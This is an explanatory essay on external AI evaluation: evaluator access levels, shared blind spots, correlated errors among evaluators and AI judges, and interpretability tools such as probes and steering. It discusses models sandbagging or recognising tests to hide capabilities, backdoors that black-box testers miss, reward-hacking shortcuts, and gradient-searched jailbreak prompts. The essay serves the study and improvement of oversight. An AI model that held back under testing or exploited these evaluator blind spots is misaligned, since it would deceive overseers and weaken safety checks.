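# Giving external AI evaluators different kinds of access and different methods

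## What do external evaluators get to see, and why might they all miss the same thing?

External evaluators are organisations separate from an AI developer that test its models or its safety claims about them. They mostly look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the people in charge of the model. The usual reason for bringing in outsiders is that otherwise "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote that Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises.

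Governments run some of these evaluators. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are nonprofits, such as METR, which measures how long a task an AI system can finish on its own. Still others are companies, such as the security firm Irregular, which tests models' hacking ability.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 is a fairly typical case. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside organisations tested the model before release for long-running autonomous work, scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own), deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. The testers included METR, Irregular, SecureBio (which works on biological risks) and Apollo Research (which specialises in scheming). OpenAI gave testers early versions of the model and a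 selection of its own results. Some also got versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read the model's reasoning.

Suppose, as an invented example, that all four organisations had reported finding no dangerous capability. Suppose also that the model had one, but deliberately did worse whenever it could tell it was being tested. Then all four would have examined a model that was holding back, and their reports together would provide little more evidence than a single report. Each report would be a miss, meaning that the model has the dangerous property and the evaluator does not find it. A property that several evaluators would all miss for the same reason is in their shared blind spot.

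### Why finding nothing is hard to interpret

An evaluator learns that a model can do something by getting the model to do it. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. The results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. The same model can finish a long task in one harness but never in another.

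OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a UK AISI test of models' ability to attack a simulated computer network. When UK AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the largest budget. An evaluator who had stopped at 10 million tokens would have honestly reported a score that was too low, and another evaluator with the same budget would probably have confirmed it. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation of this kind a measurement failure and recommends that evaluators present such results as lower bounds.

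A model may also refuse a dangerous task that it could perform, and a careless scorer will count the refusal as inability. Or the model may sandbag, which means underperforming strategically. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it know that high scores might lead to the removal of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, so its behavior showed little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of the reasoning samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, against 0% in the comparison condition. This shows that a model can often recognize a test, which it would need to do to hide something from every tester at once, but it falls well short of showing that GPT-5.5 hid anything.

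Tests can also overstate what a model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a human about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks. Somebody usually investigates a false alarm like this, but nobody has an obvious reason to investigate a clean result, especially when three other organisations got one too.

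### Access to the model, to information, and for how long

What an evaluator can elicit from a model depends on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into model access, model information and evaluation time. The division is useful because people often use "access" to mean all three, and a developer can provide plenty of one but little of another.

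Model access runs from black-box through grey-box to white-box. With black-box access an evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. This sounds like what any customer has, but it can include several things that customers do not get:

- A *helpful-only model* is a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If the ordinary version declines to explain how to grow a pathogen and the helpful-only version gives a poor explanation, the evaluator has learned something about ability and not just about manners.
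- A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model from some point during training. Checkpoints let an evaluator start before the final version exists, and compare versions.
- A *raw chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, without any summarising or filtering by the developer. An evaluator who reads it can sometimes see that a model failed because it chose to.

Grey-box access lets evaluators see part of what lies behind the model's outputs, or change the model in limited ways. They may see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, which gives a more precise estimate of how likely an answer is than counting answers over many runs. They may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data they choose. White-box access gives evaluators the whole model: its weights, its activations (the numbers the network computes as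 it runs) and its gradients (how a small change in one quantity inside the network would alter the result).

Evaluators can be given information about the model's training data, planned deployment set-up, internal test results, and safeguards. This mostly helps them target their tests. An evaluator who knows which hazardous topics were in the training data can test those topics more thoroughly, and one who has the developer's full test transcripts can check whether a low score came from the model's limited ability or from a weak test.

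From these ingredients Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw chains of thought and a switch for the safety filters | Adds fine-tuning on custom data, control over sampling, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any chosen objective, and the filters themselves |
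| Information | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, brief statements about internal results, design and performance of safeguards | Adds tool configurations, run-time settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | Adds the contents of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
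| What an evaluator can do | Find obvious vulnerabilities and give basic assurance | Build and repeat tailored tests, and put safeguards under real pressure | Search inside the model for hidden behaviour, and verify the developer's reported results |

The levels are not perfectly tidy. For instance, the paper's overview of model access classes viewing activations as grey-box access, but no evaluator gets activations until AL3. More access on one of the three dimensions also can't always make up for less on another. Token probabilities can partly make up for a shortage of time, because evaluators learn more from each run. But a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input) stays very hard to find from outside the model, even for an evaluator who has the whole dataset and the model's specification.

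Charnock and colleagues think that AL1 suits minor updates, AL2 suits large jumps in capability, and AL3 suits cases where a release decision depends on the result. They also think developers can clearly provide AL2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is less time than even AL1 provides.

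### What counts as "appropriate" access

The levels are partly an attempt to define the access that European rules call for. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with severe risks, signatories promise external evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. This access is to include, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, token scores, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

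This depends on what "appropriate" means. The glossary that the European Commission (2025) published with the Code defines it as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative than either. Best practice means what developers already accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risk. Charnock and colleagues match their AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to the more innovative methods.

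Treating AL1 as the legal minimum looks lenient. The Code's first recital says that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, and a separate provision calls for at least state-of-the-art elicitation, with fine-tuning as one example. Given this wording, a developer with a big new model would have some trouble defending black-box access alone. Matching AL1 to the legal minimum is an interpretation in any case, and Charnock and colleagues themselves say that best practice may not be enough to comply.

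Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to 4 December 2025. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. AEF-1 calls for evaluators to have enough technical access to assess whatever they are testing. It also recommends access to system prompts, facts about training, the developer's own results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. Where customers can fine-tune a model, evaluators should be able to as well.

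Both documents set minimum requirements for access. These help against the worst arrangements, but two evaluators can both have the minimum access and see exactly the same things.

### What evaluators have in common

External evaluators can all miss the same thing because they often have the same tier of access. By default, OpenAI gives testers models that are public or ready for the public, and it gives deeper access when a particular evaluation needs it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters work. But GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the general pattern up to September 2026 as testing through external interfaces before deployment. If ten organisations send ordinary inputs to the backdoored model and none happens on the trigger, all ten will see a well-behaved model, and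 an eleventh with the same access probably will too.

Evaluators who have only a few days use existing prompts, harnesses and tests because they have no time to build new ones, so they will all miss a capability that shows up only in a purpose-built harness. They also tend to get access at the same point in a model's life. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, external evaluators often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. Some of the worst things a model could do might happen earlier, while the developer is using it internally. Apollo gives the example of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, that arose long before there was a final checkpoint to test.

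Outside teams use their own methods, but they usually agree with the developer on what question to study. After incidents during outside hacking tests in 2026, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope with testers and how it assesses their requests for lowered safeguards, so it evidently has a large say in both. When UK AISI looked for ways around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, it found an attack that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. If a list like that omits a category of attack, every team that works from it will leave that category out too.

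Cost can also narrow the scope of an external evaluation. OpenAI itself fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models to estimate the worst that an attacker could achieve, then asked outsiders to review the method and results instead of repeating the work. The reviewers' comments led to changes in the experiment, but they were all looking at the same set of runs.

A public benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks contain faulty tasks, such as ones with a wrong answer key, a missing file, or a scoring requirement that isn't in the instructions. These faults make the model look weaker than it is in the report of every evaluator who uses the benchmark. Well-known tests are probably also easier for a model to recognise as tests. If no popular benchmark covers a skill, all the evaluators may fail to test it.

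*Software tools.* METR has moved its testing from the Vivaria framework to Inspect, which UK AISI built and many others use. OpenAI now asks evaluators testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through its own agent software, Codex, and sends them guidance on getting the most out of the models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which links government bodies from nine countries and the EU, has produced guidance for third-party evaluators. In another account from the network, UK AISI (2026) mentions members demonstrating their evaluation tools to one another.

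Shared tools make results comparable, and a small organisation with a week to spare should not spend it rewriting a harness. But if the shared harness lacks a useful feature, all the evaluators using it may underrate a model. For example, GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's own hacking tests when the harness condenses earlier material so that the model can keep working from it. Evaluators whose shared harness can't do this would all underrate the model. Shared elicitation advice should make each evaluator better, but it may also lead them all to try the same techniques.

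Evaluation staff who trained in the same few places may think of the same threats and prompts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that the same names recur on the boards of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations, and that many of these organisations grew with money from the effective altruism movement. His complaint is about ties to industry and donors, however, and overlapping boards are weak evidence about how anyone designs a test. It is plausible that similar backgrounds lead evaluators to miss the same things, but the overlap in names and money does not establish it.

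Evaluators also share a pressure that comes from needing the developer to invite them back if they want to see the next model. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 has no remedy for this. If he is right, several evaluators might each describe an ambiguous result a little more gently than they otherwise would, even without coordinating or sharing a technical flaw. OpenAI also reviews testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and must approve them before they appear. Using more varied methods would not remove the need for an invitation or the developer's control over publication.

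These shared conditions are documented, but how often they have led evaluators to miss the same thing is not. The claim that they cause shared misses is an inference from how the tests work, and a problem that every evaluator misses goes unreported.

### Five ways to make the errors less alike

The proposals that follow all try to break one or more of these similarities:

1. Give some evaluators access to a model's internals, or the ability to fine-tune it, while others keep black-box access.
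2. Give some evaluators a much longer testing window.
3. Assign evaluators distinct methods, so that they do not all start with the same prompts and benchmarks.
4. Rotate red teams, the groups that attack a model or its safeguards in search of failures, so that new people look at each model.
5. Pay for research on elicitation by people who do not depend on the developer, so that evaluators have techniques the developer did not hand them.

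The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* appeared on 18 September 2026 as an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell; Transluce later put the number above 200. The letter concerns embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems and people. The signatories want each frontier company to take in several evaluation organisations across a range of risk areas, to bring in different viewpoints and expertise. They also want evaluators to be allowed to disclose where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. Such disclosure matters because if one of four evaluators finds something and the public sees only a joint summary, most readers lose the benefit of having several evaluators.

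The letter's fifth condition is that embedded evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' data. This would give all of them more access, but it would not create the unequal tiers that the letter never asks for. Equal access at this level is less of a problem than equal access through a chat window, because people who can examine a model in many ways may choose different ones, though nothing guarantees that they will. Developers also do not yet seem ready to offer this access to every evaluator. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026 for a first phase of embedded work, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

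The full five-part mix combines separate proposals, each with its own evidence and drawbacks. It is not the Forum's programme, and the EU Code does not require it.

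## How much does another evaluator add when errors are shared?

Each of the five proposals costs something, and whether it is worth the cost depends on how much evidence one more evaluator adds.

How much another evaluator adds depends on the correlation between the two evaluators' errors, usually written *r*. When *r* = 0, knowing that one evaluator was wrong doesn't help you guess whether the other was, and when *r* = 1, they are always wrong together.

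### The effective number of evaluators

Suppose *n* evaluators each estimate the same quantity, such as how long a task a model can finish on its own, and somebody averages their estimates. Suppose also that their errors are typically about the same size and that every pair has the same correlation *r*. If the errors are independent, averaging divides their variance (the standard measure of spread) by *n*. If they are correlated, part of the error is common to everyone and survives the averaging, so the variance falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of what it was for one evaluator. A group of *m* independent evaluators would bring it down to 1/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of evaluators, meaning how many fully independent evaluators would give as much information as the actual group:

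effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five evaluators with *r* = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent evaluators. With *r* = 0.2, they are equivalent to 5/1.8, or about 2.8.

As *n* grows, the effective number rises toward a ceiling of 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.6 the ceiling is about 1.7, and fifty evaluators would have an effective number of 1.6. So lowering *r* from 0.6 to 0.2 among five evaluators gains more than adding any number of evaluators like the first five. This is the basic reason to spend money on making evaluators different and not only on having more of them.

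### What several clean reports are worth

The formula is about averages, but people who read safety evaluations usually need to know whether a model has a dangerous capability. One evaluator demonstrating the capability is normally enough to establish that, so the group fails only when every member misses it.

In a simple model with invented numbers, four black-box evaluators share a blind spot that contains 20% of dangerous properties. Each evaluator also misses 12.5% of the properties outside it, independently of the others, so each misses 30% overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). The share that all four miss is 20.0% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁴). If their miss rates were still 30% but their errors were fully independent, that share would be only 0.8% (0.3⁴).

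Using this to judge a model requires a starting probability. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous property, and evaluators never raise false alarms.

| Clean reports | All miss, shared blind spot | Chance the model is still dangerous | All miss, independent | Chance the model is still dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 7.0% | 30.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 21.3% | 5.0% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
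| 3 | 20.2% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. One evaluator gives clean reports to all 800 safe models and 60 dangerous ones, so 7.0% of the models with clean reports (60 of 860) are dangerous. With four evaluators who share the blind spot, 40 dangerous models still get clean reports from all four, and the share falls to 4.8% (40 of 840). If the evaluators' errors were independent, fewer than two dangerous models would get clean reports from all four.

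So the first report accounts for most of the reduction in risk, the second adds a little, and the third and fourth add almost nothing. A reader who wrongly assumed the four reports were independent would put the remaining risk at 0.2%, less than a twentieth of the correct figure. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* describes the same danger when several AI models vote on a label, where treating dependent voters as independent can produce answers that are confident and wrong.

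The result is sensitive to the size of the blind spot, which nobody has measured. If the blind spot contained 5% of dangerous properties, and each evaluator still missed 30% of them overall, the chance of danger after four clean reports would be 1.3%.

Knowing *r* would not be enough either to tell a developer whether more evaluators of the same kind would help, because the same correlation can have different causes. In the example with the 20% blind spot, *r* is 0.58, which makes the four evaluators worth about 1.5 by the formula. But *r* would also be 0.58, and each evaluator would still miss 30%, if 42% of dangerous properties were hard to find, each evaluator independently missed a hard one 71% of the time, and none ever missed an easy one. In that case all four would miss only 10.7%, and adding evaluators of the same kind would bring that figure closer to zero, whereas with a true blind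 spot it would stay at 20% however many were added.

### Why teams that never speak still fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. They hoped the versions would fail independently, as worn-out hardware parts more or less do.

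Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by separate teams do not fail independently, even if the teams have no contact. In their model, an input's difficulty is the share of all possible teams whose program would fail on it. For any particular input, two randomly chosen teams fail independently, so the chance that both fail is the difficulty squared. Across all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of those squares. Independence would require it to be the square of the average difficulty. The actual chance exceeds that by the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

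The same reasoning applies to evaluators looking for dangerous properties. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of missing each property in one half and a 50% chance of missing each in the other, harder half, so that it misses 30% on average. Two such teams both miss 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.5², or 13%, rather than the 9% that independence would give. If the first team misses a property, it is more likely to be from the harder half, so the second team's chance of missing it rises from 30% to 43%.

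The gap, four percentage points here, can be much larger in relative terms when failures are rare. Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example where about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of programs to fail, and the average program fails on about one input in 5,000. With majority voting, five versions fail about 100 times less often than one. If their failures were independent, they would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Eckhardt and Lee had to make up the distribution of difficulty because nobody had data on it.

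In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two universities, on opposite sides of the United States, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million more and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

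Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. The test statistic for independence was 100.51, well above the cut-off of 2.33 for rejecting independence.

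The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed first all involved programs from both universities, so sharing a classroom does not explain them. Some came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is fine in pure mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. The programmers also gave very similar answers about which parts had caused them the most trouble.

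Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not say that multiple versions were useless. Some supporters of N-version programming still criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The narrow result that these programs did not fail independently is hard to dispute, even though the programmers had been kept apart about as well as was reasonably possible.

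### Choosing a method that finds the hard cases easy

If teams fail together because they find the same cases hard, a second team is more useful when it finds different cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the Eckhardt-Lee model to teams with different methods, giving each method its own pattern of difficulty. The benefit of a second team then depends partly on the covariance of the two patterns, which is positive when both methods tend to struggle with the same cases and negative when one tends to do well where the other does badly.

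The team in the earlier example misses half of the properties with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.5. If a second team's method reverses these probabilities, the chance that both teams miss any given property is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. That is lower than the 9% expected if their misses were independent, and much lower than the 13% for two teams with the same method, although each team still misses 30% of the properties on average.

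This formal case for assigning evaluators different methods depends only on where each method is weak, not on whether any method is better overall. Littlewood and Miller also found an optimal way to allocate different methods in certain systems that work as long as any one version works. A group of evaluators resembles such a system because it succeeds if any one of them finds the property. Littlewood and Miller found no comparably simple rule for systems that need two out of three versions to work.

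It is easy to construct a theoretical example of two evaluators who together miss fewer faults than they would if their errors were independent, but such pairs might be rare in practice. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) extended the theory from writing programs to finding faults in them, which is closer to what evaluators do. They applied it to an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters had trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test programs by running them. The final data covered 27 checkers and 36 testers, who looked for 16 faults that the experimenters had planted in two programs. The faults came from real signalling work, and either method could in principle find any of them.

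Checkers missed 43% of the faults on average and testers missed 48%, but they missed different ones. For example, 94% of testers missed one fault that only 15% of checkers missed. Another escaped 81% of checkers and 28% of testers. Littlewood and colleagues then calculated what pairs would leave behind:

- Two checkers would leave 24.4% of the faults.
- Two testers would leave 30.6%.
- One checker and one tester would leave 18.9%, slightly better than the 20.6% that independence implies.

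The checkers did better than the testers, but replacing one of two checkers with a tester still improved the result. The size of the benefit varied by program. In one, the methods complemented each other well, and a mixed pair would miss 17.9% of faults. In the other, the methods had a slight tendency to miss the same faults, and a mixed pair would miss 19.9%, slightly more than if their misses were independent but still less than two checkers would miss.

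These are calculations for pairs that never worked together, and they assume that, for any given fault, one person's miss does not affect the other's. The experiment also used only 16 faults, and the participants were students. I think it shows that complementary weaknesses exist, but I would not use it to estimate how large they usually are.

 

In theory, too, mixing methods is not always better than repeating one. Littlewood and colleagues proved that a mixed pair beats two uses of the same method whenever using either method twice would work equally well. If one method is much stronger, using it twice can beat the mix. An evaluator with an unusual but weak technique could therefore add less than a second competent team using the standard one.

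*Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), describes two ways for engineers to get diversity. They can keep teams apart and hope that people naturally do things differently, or force the difference by imposing different tools and methods. Airbus used diverse software in its A320 family. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. At the time of the review, nobody had reported a catastrophe from software design faults in the safety-critical systems that used diverse versions, but there was too little public data to tell how much the diversity had contributed. Evaluators who stop comparing notes to stay independent would have a problem similar to the one Boeing wanted to avoid,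 since comparing notes is a good way to find a broken task or a badly configured harness.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

More recently, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 AI models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after accounting for company.

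Part of the excess correlation may come from the Eckhardt-Lee effect. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, 2026) reanalysed the same kind of data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and some turned slightly negative. But this correction can hide real similarity. When they fitted the statistical model only to OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common, the correlation among them vanished too, because it treated the questions they all missed as difficult.

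If every evaluator misses a dangerous property, their clean reports are equally misleading whether the property was hard to find or the evaluators were too alike. The dispute over the cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because a new method helps only if the property is hard to find with the old method but not with every method.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula directly. Developers often use AI models to judge other models' answers, and sometimes have several judges vote. Kohli gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority answer counted as correct.

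The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

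Kohli used disagreement among the human labellers as an outside measure of item difficulty. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer breakdown. So item difficulty, at least as people experience it, does not seem to be the main cause of the gap. The "correct" answer is debatable where the labellers were split, but even on items where at least 80% of them agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent ones.

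Kohli also estimated that panels of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 judges, about twice as many. This comparison is rough because Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from the pool of human answers, which breaks any link between one person's mistakes on different items. The estimate therefore reflects the effect of hard items but not of, say, two labellers having learned the same bad habit.

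Different prompts barely changed the result, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Using models from different companies did not help much either. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 configurations of AI judges to check labels for online shopping data, reports a clearer benefit from mixing model families, with a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The 21 configurations were still worth only about 2.6 independent votes, although this panel did outperform each of its members.

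*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on judging which of two responses was better. Three frontier judges from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time, but they tended to err together, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges, made by giving each of five small open-weight models two prompts, were far less accurate but worth 3.5 independent judges.

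| Panel | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, shopping labels | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, the six plus five open-weight judges | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

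The last two rows are the most relevant to evaluators. Adding five weaker open-weight judges doubled the effective number of judges, because their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the frontier judges. But a higher effective number did not always produce better verdicts. On this dataset, the three frontier judges reached 93.3% by majority vote, while the mixed panel of eleven reached 91.5%. On a second dataset, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best.

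Majority voting partly explains the difference. Weak judges can outvote strong ones, which reduces accuracy even when their errors are independent. A weak evaluator who finds a real danger does not have to outvote anyone if the finding can be checked. Independence is therefore more valuable in a search for dangerous properties than in a vote.

### How far the comparison goes

Programs and AI judges are only analogues of evaluation organisations. A judge answers a fixed question once, whereas an evaluation team chooses its questions, follows up on odd results, combines several techniques, and may spend days on one suspicious transcript. These differences could make two teams' errors less alike than two judges' errors.

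Other differences point the opposite way. A model may sandbag to hide its abilities from evaluators, a problem that doesn't arise with radar data. If two organisations use AI judges to score their transcripts, the judges' correlated errors may also carry over directly into their results.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of *r* for external AI evaluators. The figures of 0.2 to 0.6 from AI judges make the earlier examples look reasonable, but they are no substitute for measuring *r* among evaluators. The true value probably varies with the risk being tested. Two teams that test hacking ability with the same harness may share far more errors than two teams that look for deception. To estimate *r*, several organisations would have to independently test the same models for properties that someone else already knew the models had.

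## What can an evaluator find with access to a model's internals?

A second evaluator adds the most when it can easily find problems that the first one is likely to miss. Access to a model's internals might make this possible, because an evaluator who can see the model's intermediate computations doesn't have to stumble on the one input that makes it misbehave.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out this argument at length. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models had black-box access and a little documentation. Casper and colleagues objected that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to cover, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, but it can't show that none does. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency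 to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can only collect answers given to conservative and liberal users and look for differences. If no classifier could tell from the model's internals which kind of user it was talking to, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander to political views. (A large model probably does register such things, so the test would seldom give this reassurance.)

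*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that evaluators need at least black-box access, partly because the results of black-box tests are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. That guarantee holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which was a safer assumption in 2024 than it is now.

### How activations become evidence

A language model passes each token of its input through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, several thousand long in a large model. These numbers are called activations, and they change with the input. The weights, which are fixed after training, determine how one layer's activations turn into the next layer's.

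A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one property off the activations. An evaluator who wanted a probe for deception would do roughly this:

1. Collect some hundreds or thousands of texts in which the model is either honest or deceptive, and label them.
2. Run the model on each text and save the activations *h* from one layer.
3. Fit a direction *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* is high for the deceptive texts and low for the honest ones.
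4. Try the probe on texts of a different kind from those in step 1.

Training the probe takes little computing, since the model only has to process each text once and an ordinary laptop can do the fitting. The hard part is choosing the examples. If most of the deceptive texts are about money, the probe may detect money instead of deception, which step 4 is meant to catch.

A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. *Sparse autoencoders* don't have this limitation. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. In its basic form, training minimises

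‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction, *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, and λ sets how heavily to penalise using many features at once. People, or another AI model, then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "criticism of governments". Training one usually takes activations from hundreds of millions of tokens or more, and a lot of computing, but after that anybody can reuse it. The names are guesses, and some features have no obvious meaning.

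Anthropic has used such features to choose which training transcripts to read. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts and selected those where features for concepts like deception or reward hacking were unusually active. It then grouped the selected transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

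Both tools show that something in the activations correlates with a property. To find out whether it *causes* anything, an evaluator has to change it. *Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction *v* to the activations *h* at one layer, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, and then letting the model continue. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got their directions by running pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one with an honest response and one with a dishonest response, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. They then added the result at layer 40 of the model. If steering against the direction for "this is a test" makes a model behave worse, its good behaviour depended at least partly on that representation. A very large α can also break the model, so a careful evaluator compares the result with the effect of a random direction of the same size.

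Gradients are mostly useful for finding inputs that lead to bad outputs. An evaluator picks an output the model shouldn't produce, then repeatedly uses the gradient to find changes to the input that make that output more likely. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues point out that people would be unlikely to find them through intuition or black-box search. Evaluators with only black-box access can still get some of this benefit by running a gradient search on an open model and trying the resulting prompts on a closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

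| Technique | What the evaluator needs | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Well-chosen labelled examples, little computing | Reading activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | A great deal of text and computing, or a ready-made autoencoder, and patience in interpreting features | Reading activations |
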